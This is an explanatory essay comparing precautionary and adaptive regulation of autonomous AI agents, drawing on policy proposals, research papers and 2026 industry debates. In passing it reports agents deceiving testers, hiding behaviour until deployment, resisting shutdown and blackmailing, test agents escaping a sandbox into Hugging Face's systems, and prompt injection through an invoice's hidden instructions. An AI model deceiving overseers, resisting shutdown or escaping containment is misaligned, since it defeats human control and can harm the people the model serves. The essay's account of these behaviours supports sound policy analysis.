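# Precautionary and Adaptive Regulation of Autonomous AI Agents

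## What do precautionary and adaptive regulation of AI agents mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps towards it and acts on outside systems with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers' questions and do routine office work, and many people use them for personal tasks. Under precautionary regulation, the state restricts agents before anyone has shown that they cause harm, and the firm that builds or offers an agent must show that it is safe enough. Under adaptive regulation, the state lets firms deploy agents under controls and revises the rules as evidence comes in, through a process planned in advance. A single rule can be both precautionary and adaptive, although writers on technology policy often present the two as opposing approaches.

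### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company tells an agent to settle its supplier invoices by the end of the month. The agent reads the invoices, looks up the matching purchase orders, decides that two invoices from one supplier are duplicates, writes to another supplier whose bank details have changed, and pays the rest. Nobody specified these steps in advance, and with a different batch the agent may take different ones or hand part of the work to a second agent. The company keeps what *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls "goal autonomy", the choice of what to achieve, and gives the agent "solution autonomy", the choice of how to achieve it.

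A chatbot running on the same language model could tell a clerk which invoices look overdue, but the clerk would still make the payment. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives a similar example from finance, where a language model can describe an investment strategy, while an agent can execute the trades.

The definition is a working one. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which published one of the first government frameworks for agents, acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) instead lists common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over several steps towards a goal that the user defines. There was also no clear legal definition by the end of 2025, according to a researcher cited in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). The lack of an agreed definition matters once a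 statute attaches duties to the word "agent", because the statute must then distinguish agents from software that follows a fixed script, such as the payment software firms have long used.

The invoice agent involves several parties. The developer trains the model. The deployer, perhaps a maker of accounting software, adapts it into a service. The user is the company that sets the task. Reed and colleagues add the recipient, who feels the effects but had no part in producing them. Here that is the supplier, who may or may not get paid. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, calls the developer the "provider" and the professional user the "deployer". Reed and colleagues find these terms unhelpful because they obscure the firms between the developer and the user.

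No single party can give a regulator complete information, because each knows something the others do not. The developer knows how the model tends to fail but has never seen the company's ledgers, and the company may never have heard of those failures. The deployer customises the model for the setting in which harm would occur, but is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer.

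### Why agents are harder to regulate than systems that advise

When an AI system only advises, a person makes the final decision and can be held legally responsible for it. This arrangement is weaker in practice because people come to approve the system's recommendations without checking them, though employers can counter that with training and procedures. An agent that acts on its own removes the person from the final decision.

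Most regulation assumes that a firm can foresee the risks of its own activity and put controls in place. AI agents undermine this assumption because they choose their own steps. Firms are also responsible for employees whose every move they cannot predict, but Reed and colleagues think the analogy fails because an agent does not decide as a person does. It imitates causal reasoning and may mistake a correlation for a cause, and its later explanation of a decision may not match how it reached that decision. A firm that asks its agent why it paid the wrong supplier may get a plausible but false answer.

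*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a small experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suitable drinks and adjusted its stock to what employees liked, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and ended the month at a loss. With better models, and a second agent as its "CEO", the shop did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then went to the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. One vending machine proves little about agents in general, and the models have improved since. But any rule that relies on testing before release has to account for the possibility that, as happened here, good results in one setting will not carry over to another.

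Speed is a further difficulty. An invoice agent can make several hundred payments in a few hours, and a monthly audit will find the duplicates only after the money has gone. Tech Policy Press' *Governing AI Agents with Democratic Algorithmic Institutions* argues that manual checks and periodic reviews cannot keep pace with such systems, so supervision has to become continuous and largely automatic. IMDA also accepts that people cannot watch every workflow at scale, but it draws a milder conclusion and would have them approve only significant steps, above all irreversible ones. IMDA's framing seems better because late discovery does not always do much harm. A company can usually recover a duplicate payment to a regular supplier, whereas a deleted database or a transfer to a fraudster may be beyond repair by the time anyone looks.

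The risk also depends on what people allow the agent to access. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the tools and transactions open to it, from its autonomy, the extent to which it decides when and how to act. An agent that can only read the invoice database can do limited damage however freely it plans. With write access it can corrupt the records, and if it is connected to the bank it can empty the account. A "computer use" agent, which operates a screen and browser as a person would, can do nearly anything its user could do at the same computer. Autonomy varies separately, since a manager may approve every payment, approve only those above a set amount, or approve none in advance and audit them afterwards. Two companies can therefore run the same model on the same task and face quite different risks.

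Errors can also spread from one agent to another. In IMDA's example, one agent in a supply chain generates a made-up inventory figure, which leads later agents to order too much or too little stock.

Regulators therefore can't fully assess an agent's risks by inspecting its model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that laws which sort AI products by intended use before sale will miss risks that appear later, when someone gives an agent a new tool or uses it in a new setting. Who should decide what agents may use and where they may work is also unsettled. *Governing AI Agents* lists access to data, tools and systems among the field's contested questions.

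### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. It was a response to cases where authorities disregarded early signs of danger because nobody had proved a causal link, and the damage was done before anyone proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos and lung disease as an example.

The best-known official wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". This is the weak form of the principle, which removes an excuse for inaction without requiring any particular action. It applies only when the threatened damage is grave and the remedy is worth its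 cost. In the case of invoice agents, a financial supervisor could not refuse to consider a cap on payments merely because nobody had yet measured how often agents pay the wrong account. The supervisor could still reject the cap on other grounds.

The strong form dates to January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement differs from the Rio text in two ways. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity raises threats of harm, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it moves the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of the activity. The organisers' announcement added that those responsible for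 the activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". Applied to a new technology, this means no deployment until the developer or deployer has shown that the product is safe.

Supporters and critics of the precautionary principle disagree about how much developers must prove. The policy writer Adam Thierer, in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay for the blog Technology Liberation Front, describes precaution as restricting or even banning innovations until their creators prove that they will cause no theoretical harm. Nobody could meet that standard for an invoice agent, or even for a human clerk doing the same work. A licence that requires applicants to show that an agent is safe enough for a stated use sets a much lower standard, but it is still precautionary because they bear the burden of proof.

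Philosophers disagree about whether either form is useful. According to the critics Steel describes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the weak form is trivial because no reasonable person demands certainty before taking care, and the strong form is incoherent because precautions carry risks too, so the principle forbids what it requires. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein presses the second objection in *Precautions & nature*. Steel's answer starts from proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the size of the risk, though he grants that this idea needs more work before it can meet the objection. Proportionality does at least show that a ban is only one measure among many, contrary to a common view of precaution. A regulator worried about invoice agents could require a test before release, a human signature above a certain sum, or a licence for the deployer. The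 weak and strong forms are better understood as regions on a scale, along which versions of the principle differ in how serious the harm must be, how much evidence triggers action, and what action follows.

### Adaptive regulation and the four features of emerging technologies

Adaptive regulation begins from what regulators do not know. Wiener's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends it as the default for emerging technologies, because these often have four features that ordinary risk regulation handles badly:

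1. Information is scarce at the start. No one has a long record of how often agents misdirect payments, or under what conditions.
2. The technology keeps changing. The model inside an invoice agent may give way to a new one several times while a legislature debates a single bill.
3. Extreme outcomes are possible, both harmful and beneficial. Wiener calls these tail risks and tail opportunities, after the thin ends of a probability curve.
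4. People react to the rules. A cap of €10,000 per payment may simply teach firms, or their agents, to split large invoices in two.

Adaptive regulation is Wiener's response to the first two. The regulator makes a rule based on what it knows, keeps gathering evidence, and revisits the rule, either by looking back at how it has worked or through reviews at regular intervals. For extreme outcomes, he also recommends specifying the possible extremes and working through scenarios before any of them occurs. For reactions, he recommends that regulators plan to cope with some harm as well as to prevent it. Advocates of flexible rules can easily leave out these additions. Periodic review works well for errors that are frequent and small enough to learn from, but it offers little protection against a disaster that comes before the first review.

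Adaptive regulation predates the current wave of AI agents. The International Risk Governance Council held a conference on it in January 2016, with Wiener on the scientific committee, and published a report titled *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*. The word "planning" is essential because all law changes eventually, but in adaptive regulation the change is planned. The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017) describe measures of this kind as "procedural resilience", a decision process that helps authorities detect trouble early and adjust where no one can predict the risks. In the AI literature, *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) draws the same contrast more sharply, between rules that evolve alongside the technology and "rigid one-and-done provisions".

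### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Rigid provisions are a worry because technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which lawyers call the pacing problem. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, before the agents it now has to cover were widely used. Existing rules also tend to stay as they are. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 percent had been updated only once. A rule may go unchanged because it still fits, but that is not safe to assume when the rule covers a product that changes every few months.

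Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem but would not solve a deeper one, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but does not know which changes are needed. By the time the harms are clear, firms and infrastructure depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A government could restrict agents' access to bank payments fairly easily today, but it would have only a rough idea of which restrictions would help. In ten years it would have the data, but suppliers, banks and payroll departments might have rebuilt their systems around agents and let go of the staff who used to do the work.

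Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, adds a political argument to this account. American agencies must have extensive information before they may regulate, so they put off making rules while the effects of a new technology remain uncertain. In the meantime the young industry consolidates and gains influence, and by the time an agency can justify a rule, the industry is strong enough to block it. His examples include fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars. On this view, waiting for evidence uses up the period in which regulation is politically possible.

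The dilemma alone does not favour either school. Supporters of precaution will conclude that the state should act while action is easy, and accept that it will sometimes restrict the wrong thing. Supporters of adaptive regulation will try to keep control easy for longer by including a power to revise the rule before an industry has grown up around it.

### Two questions in one dispute

The debate between precaution and adaptation conflates two questions: how strict a rule should be when it takes effect, and whether it should include a process for changing it. Precaution concerns strictness, while adaptive regulation mainly concerns change. The answers can combine in four ways, which the table shows with possible rules for the invoice agent.

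| | No planned revision | Planned revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict start** | A law bans agents from making payments and sets no date for review. | A law bans agents from making payments for 18 months while a regulator runs supervised trials, then has the regulator lift, narrow or renew the ban. |
| **Permissive start** | A law lets companies give agents any payment authority they like and provides for no review. | Agents may pay small invoices from the first day; deployers report errors, and a regulator raises or lowers the limit every year. |

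The usual contrast between precautionary and adaptive regulation leaves out strict rules with planned revision. Serious proposals of this kind exist, and they combine initial caution with a plan for learning. Wansley defends what he calls an experimentalist model, in which agencies may impose moratoria on risky new technologies. The OECD takes a related position on hydrogen energy, saying that how much precaution an application warrants is "not a yes-or-no question" and calls for stepwise and experimental approaches.

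Singapore's framework is an example of starting permissively and revising later. It gives organisations guidance without requiring them to seek permission, and IMDA called the first version, published in January 2026, "a living document". The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA issued a revised version on 20 May, with feedback from industry, new best practices and case studies. Four months is fast for regulation, but advice is much easier to revise than a binding rule that firms have already spent money to follow. Industry feedback is also a different kind of evidence from a count of errors and losses.

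Even the most permissive position leaves some regulation in place, though critics sometimes treat a permissive start as no regulation at all. Thierer, who wants innovation to be treated as innocent until proven guilty, points out that courts, contract and tort law, product recalls and consumer protection would still apply. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster, the company can sue the deployer. But general law alone does not make a regime adaptive. The lawsuit may end in a confidential settlement from which other companies learn nothing, and no official is responsible for checking whether the same fault has occurred elsewhere. An adaptive rule needs someone who must report what goes wrong, a body that reads the reports, a date or event that triggers a review, and the legal power to change the rule afterwards, none of which a government provides if it leaves agents alone and only promises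 to monitor them.

Regulators must be able to use that power both to loosen a rule and to tighten it, and each starting point makes one of these difficult. A regulator who begins with a ban must find out whether agents are safe without evidence from ordinary use, which is why the ban in the table comes with trials. One who begins with permission gets that evidence sooner, but must be able to tighten the rule even after companies have built their business on the looser one.

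## Why restrict agents before harm has been shown?

The case for restricting AI agents in advance rests on what they could do, since its supporters accept that the worst harms have not happened yet. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms from agents would be very large and irreversible.
2. Tests cannot rule those harms out before release.
3. Competing firms do not bear the full cost of the harms, so they take more risk than the public would accept.
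4. Whoever wants to deploy an agent should therefore have to show first that it is safe enough.

### How well the premises hold

The premise that agents could cause irreversible harm is a claim about what is possible. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) warned that people could permanently lose control of autonomous AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is extrapolating from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and did minimal damage. His forecast assumes that agents will become much more capable and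 still behave as badly as those did, neither of which is certain.

Whether harm can be reversed also depends on the agent. The invoice agent can lose the money in the company's account, and the bank may recover some of it. An agent that could copy itself onto thousands of machines would be far harder to withdraw. The premise of irreversibility supports restricting agents like the second, but has little bearing on most agents that companies use for office work.

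Testing a dangerous agent is difficult because a real-world trial may cause the harm being tested for, while in an artificial setting the agent may recognise the test and behave well. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) adds that an agent could act harmlessly until a set date, by which time people rely on it, or cause harm only when its supervisors are not paying attention.

However, *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) lists deception, blackmail and resistance to shutdown among the behaviours that researchers have already observed in language models. Models that hid their tendencies perfectly would have shown none of these, so the premise that agents can hide dangerous tendencies from testers is stronger for future agents than for present ones. But if no test can show that an agent is safe, a firm cannot meet its burden of proof by testing, and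 the burden amounts to a ban. Much of the disagreement among supporters of precaution is about what other evidence could count.

The premise about competition has wide support, including from the labs themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows alone loses ground to its rivals, so each keeps going. Liability ought to correct this by making firms pay for the damage they do, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

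Amodei thinks competition can also promote safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice. This may well spread practices that take little effort to adopt, but it is less likely to spread one that delays a company by several months.

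Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that holding back a safe agent does less damage than releasing a dangerous one. Cass Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle challenges that assumption. The timing of restrictions also matters. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A duty that begins at deployment would not have covered that prototype.

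### Bans on building certain agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues draw the strictest conclusion from the limits of testing. They focus on long-term planning agents, which work out how to reach a goal over a long period. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results. Switching an agent off could stop it from getting its reward, so a sufficiently capable planner has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planners in general have this incentive, however developers train them, and that tests are unlikely to reveal it in the most capable ones.

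Cohen and colleagues propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, with strict controls on the resources needed to build them and mandatory reporting. The ban would apply regardless of what an agent had done. As Osogami reports, they would class a system as dangerous once its developer had used enough resources that it might have dangerous capabilities. The only specific measure they suggest is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and they do not set a threshold. The ban has the advantage that it can be enforced without a reliable test of whether an agent is dangerous, but without such a test, a developer who had built a harmless agent above the threshold could not prove that it was harmless.

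Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, look instead at how much of the software the model controls. They distinguish five levels:

- The model produces text and has no effect on what the program does next.
- The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
- The model chooses a tool and what to put into it.
- The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
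- The model writes new code and runs it.

They object to the last of these, which they call full autonomy and define as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints".

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines how increasing autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy. An agent that guides a blind person through a busy staircase is more helpful if it needs less direction. But errors can also become more serious. At a low level of autonomy, an inaccurate model may only pick the wrong tool. If it controls many steps, it can set off a chain of errors, and with full autonomy nothing limits how far the result departs from what people wanted. The paper concludes that risk rises with the control people give up, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

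Rising risk does not by itself show where to stop, because the benefits may rise faster for some uses. The phrase about constraints matters because a ban on all agents that write and run code would remove coding agents, which are widely used. A ban only on agents operating outside fixed limits would allow a coding agent in a sealed environment as long as it stays inside, but OpenAI's agents got out of such an environment in July.

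### Limits on how far an agent may act alone

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, thinks training compute is the wrong thing to measure. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). But agents get much of their ability from computation they do after training, while working on a task. This computation is hard to total because several copies may work in parallel and one run may reuse stored results from another.

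He proposes that regulators limit the number of consecutive actions, *T*, that an agent may take without human supervision. In the simplest version of the rule, an agent may take *T* consecutive actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. If experience with *T* actions is also good, the limit can rise to *T* + 1. An agent that reaches the limit before finishing stops or continues under a person's supervision. The regulator can choose to count only actions that affect the outside world, so an invoice agent's payments and emails would count but its reading would not.

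The developer or deployer would have to file a description of the actions the agent can take, the proposed limit and how to measure it, and evidence that shorter sequences have been safe. A public authority would then decide whether to allow deployment. This combines a strict start with planned revision and gives firms a burden of proof they can meet.

The evidence would be weaker than the rule suggests. An agent with ten possible actions can combine them into 10²⁰ sequences of twenty. Testing could cover only a small sample of these, so an agent that withheld harmful behavior during testing would pass. Osogami acknowledges that the length of a sequence is not a direct measure of risk. A single payment to a fraudster can do more harm than a thousand correct payments. He also has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance. He accepts that the rule would slow the growth of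 autonomy, and says he intends this.

Boddy and Joseph look for evidence inside the model. They define agency by three properties: how rigidly a system holds to its preferences, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles. They would measure these properties with probes, simple statistical tools trained to estimate a property from the numbers a model computes, and change the properties by adjusting those numbers directly. For example, the system would adjust persistence by replacing *h*, the model's internal state at some layer, with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction that corresponds to persistence and α sets the size of the change. An operator could then turn persistence up or down with a slider.

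With such a scale, regulators could require every high-risk agent to pass a test before deployment, showing that it stays controllable and within its assigned level of agency even when testers try to provoke it. They could set lower limits for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. The law would also prohibit further development or deployment of any agent above an absolute ceiling.

If the method worked, it would partly answer the objection that agents can fake good behaviour, because the probes do not rely on behaviour. But Boddy and Joseph present it as a hypothesis that still needs testing across different agents and uses. The earlier research they build on used probes to read and alter a chatbot's internal representation of its user, such as the user's age or education. Persistence over a long task may be harder to find. Until someone shows that probes can measure it, a legislature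 would have no scale on which to set a limit.

### Mandatory tests and a power to block release

The proposal closest to existing product regulation is *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), in which Amodei, the head of an AI company, argues for treating the most advanced models somewhat as the United States treats aircraft. Any model above a compute threshold would have to undergo tests by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the tests showed unacceptable risks, but only in these four areas and with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

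Amodei did not support such a law earlier. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic instead supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures, partly to gather evidence for stricter rules later. He changed his position after Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed how well AI could find and exploit security flaws. Amodei thus came to support a precautionary rule by adapting to new evidence, and he expects still stricter measures may be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

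His plan depends on the tests that Cohen and colleagues distrust. They are likely to work better for some of the four risks than for others. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, testers mostly need to know whether the model *can* help. For loss of control, they also need to know whether the model *would* resist people, which a deceptive agent would conceal. Another gap is that the model's size triggers the tests, so a deployer who connects an approved model to a bank's payment system would face no new test, although the risk has changed.

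### The 2026 calls to slow AI development

Several months of alarming news turned a proposal about products into one about the speed of the whole field. The main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI was already speeding up the company's work but had not reached recursive self-improvement. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause development.

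On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. By 4 August there were more than 1,300, according to a congressman's announcement of his support, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later, with a neutral party to verify that every company is complying.

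Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that companies must immediately slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Governments would then try to coordinate worldwide, including with authoritarian states.

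He was not asking for a halt. He thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous agents from the weak models of the time. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Creating the option to slow AI development is easier to justify than slowing it now. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous today can still support building tools to verify a slowdown, because the tools might prove necessary and would cost little compared with the AI industry. Supporting a slowdown now also requires believing that the danger is close and that researchers will use the time well.

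In November Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation. It included a "speed limit", a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days but Anthropic adopted 14 for itself, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both measures slow Anthropic down, and they show that a company can do something alone. But Anthropic chose less than a quarter of the shortest wait its own chief executive publicly recommended, which is good evidence for the premise about competition.

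The White House preferred voluntary measures. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in late September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

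### Self-interest and competition with China

One objection to these calls is that the people making them may profit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that all AI companies slow down. A limit that binds all companies equally could preserve the leader's advantage. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

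Karpf agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to stay ahead, and that its own safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". Self-interest alone cannot explain the July statement, because the signatories work for rival companies that would not all gain from keeping their current positions in the race. But self-interest is still a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies set the thresholds and choose the evaluators.

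A harder objection to answer is that China will take the lead if the United States slows down alone. American labs and officials fear this, and Axios notes that models anyone can download are spreading advanced capabilities beyond any one government's control. This fear is one of Amodei's reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He would combine a slower pace with export controls on China and safety talks. Mowshowitz likewise argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

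That answer supports a short delay better than a long one, because delaying uses up the lead. The strength of the objection also depends on the rule. It is a serious objection to a ban on building advanced agents, which would restrain only the countries that adopted it, but a much weaker one to limits on use. For example, a country does not fall behind in research by requiring a human signature on large payments by agents.

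### Sunstein's objection and the replies to it

Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids the precautions it requires. His objection would apply even if the whole world agreed to slow down, because nobody can prove that refusing a technology is safe either. The principle seems to guide decisions only because people notice the risks of the new technology and overlook the risks of doing without it.

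Restricting agents could also cause harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure many others. If he is right, each year of delay will lead to deaths that are as irreversible as any an agent might cause. He also thinks AI will be among the best defences against other, carelessly built AI, so withholding it could leave people exposed. In accounts departments, restricting agents would leave payments to clerks, who get tired and sometimes pay fraudsters.

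Defenders of precaution can reply by limiting the principle to catastrophic harm, a narrower version that Sunstein himself has defended. If an agent might cause a disaster from which society could not recover, while holding it back means slower growth or later cures, the risks on the two sides are no longer equal. The reply works less well when both choices might lead to catastrophe. Amodei fears what would follow if authoritarian states built powerful AI first. Someone who shares that fear cannot justify restricting agents just by pointing to the worst that they might do, because restricting them could also end in catastrophe.

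Requiring a plausible mechanism of harm helps because it excludes disasters that are merely imaginable. It would not be enough to say that agents are unpredictable and might bring down the banking system. Cohen and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism, in which training that rewards results gives a capable planner a reason to avoid interruption, and therefore to deceive. Researchers have seen deception and resistance to shutdown in existing models, which supports part of this chain without showing that it ends in catastrophe. However, the requirement should not be too strict. Osogami argues that nobody can list every route to a global catastrophe in advance, and a regulator who insisted on a complete account would repeat the mistake that led to the precautionary principle.

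Measures must also be proportionate, which includes counting the risks they create. A 14-day wait delays a model's benefits by 14 days, and a government can end the wait at any time. A ban on building a whole class of agents gives up far more benefits, so it needs a stronger case. Economists have formally modelled how long a delay is worthwhile.

Even with all these limits, the principle differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis when evidence is lacking. To justify a restriction by cost-benefit analysis, a regulator needs some estimate of how likely the disaster is, and nobody has a reliable one for advanced agents. Under the limited principle, a serious threat with a plausible mechanism is enough to require the developer to provide evidence first. An invoice agent with no access beyond the company's books and bank account does not meet that condition, because its likely errors are familiar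 and mostly recoverable. A payment cap with a human signature on large transfers would deal with many of them.

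## How could existing institutions govern agents as they are deployed?

Companies have long capped payments and required signatures because clerks make mistakes and a few steal. Banks, auditors, financial supervisors and courts add their own checks. Supporters of adaptive regulation would extend these arrangements to AI agents. They claim that many failures appear only in use, that institutions already restrain powerful, fallible people, and that general rules written early tend to address the wrong problems.

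The claim about failures in use has the most evidence. Anthropic's vending-machine agent did well in one office and badly in the next. Reed and colleagues also describe how an agent's behaviour can drift after release as it accumulates interactions, so test results gradually go out of date.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) bases its claim about institutions on an analogy with the professions. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning before she prescribes a controlled drug, but she needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid registration, each from an independent source. The analogy holds only in part, because institutions restrain doctors both by blocking certain acts and by threatening punishment, and an agent has no career or savings to lose. Institutions can use the same kind of blocking controls on agents, but they have to direct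 threats of punishment at the people and firms behind those agents.

The claim about early rules is more of a problem for its supporters because it also applies to older laws. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers content that users generate or share on platforms. Reed and colleagues note that when the regulator Ofcom investigated illegal AI-generated images on X, it could examine how the platform handled them but not how the standalone Grok service created them. Legislators had written the law around an older kind of service. Most existing law is older still and contains similarly outdated assumptions. The argument therefore favours rules about outcomes, such as a ban on fraud, over rules about particular technologies, whether those rules are old or new.

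### Resilience and permission by default

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adapt. Their main policy is resilience, making society better able to absorb and recover from harm. Against AI-written scam emails, for example, they would rely more on email filters than on the model, which can't tell a scam from honest marketing. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, partly because a failure at any one of them would then do more damage.

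Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on how quickly companies adopt agents. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in consumer finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) counted more than 20 new frontier models since late 2025. He found firms piloting and deploying agents, which had been largely absent in previous years. But most firms still kept a person involved in each task, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. New models can arrive quickly while companies remain slow to give them authority. If competition pushes companies to hand over authority sooner, institutions will have less time than Narayanan and Kapoor assume.

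In testimony to a US House committee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), Thierer contrasted an American "try-first" philosophy with a European "regulate-first" one. He wants Congress to override state laws that govern how companies develop AI, including those that require audits and impact assessments. States would still punish harmful uses afterwards under laws that apply to everyone, so they would not need to forecast those uses. He quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that existing consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI systems. He would also let Congress consider light federal rules, such as transparency requirements.

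The two versions require different things of the state. Resilience requires someone to build the filters, staff the supervisory bodies and rehearse the recovery in advance. Thierer mostly wants governments to refrain from adding obstacles, and he relies on laws that take effect once someone has noticed a harm and complained. Such laws work better for one large loss than for small losses spread over thousands of customers, who each have little reason to sue.

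### A payment of 40,000 dollars to a new supplier

Suppose a manager at a manufacturing company asks the invoice agent to pay a new supplier of machine parts $40,000. The supplier may be a fraudster with a convincing invoice, or the company may owe only $4,000. The invoice may also contain hidden instructions for the agent to ignore its limits, a trick known as prompt injection. The company should assume that the agent won't notice any of these problems.

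As a first control, the company gives the agent its own account on the payment system and names a manager who answers for what it does. If the agent worked through a clerk's login, nobody could tell afterwards which of them had made a payment. A financial supervisor can require a bank to name such a person, but a parts manufacturer mostly decides for itself. This control catches an outsider's agent posing as the company's own, but not the company's own agent misreading an invoice.

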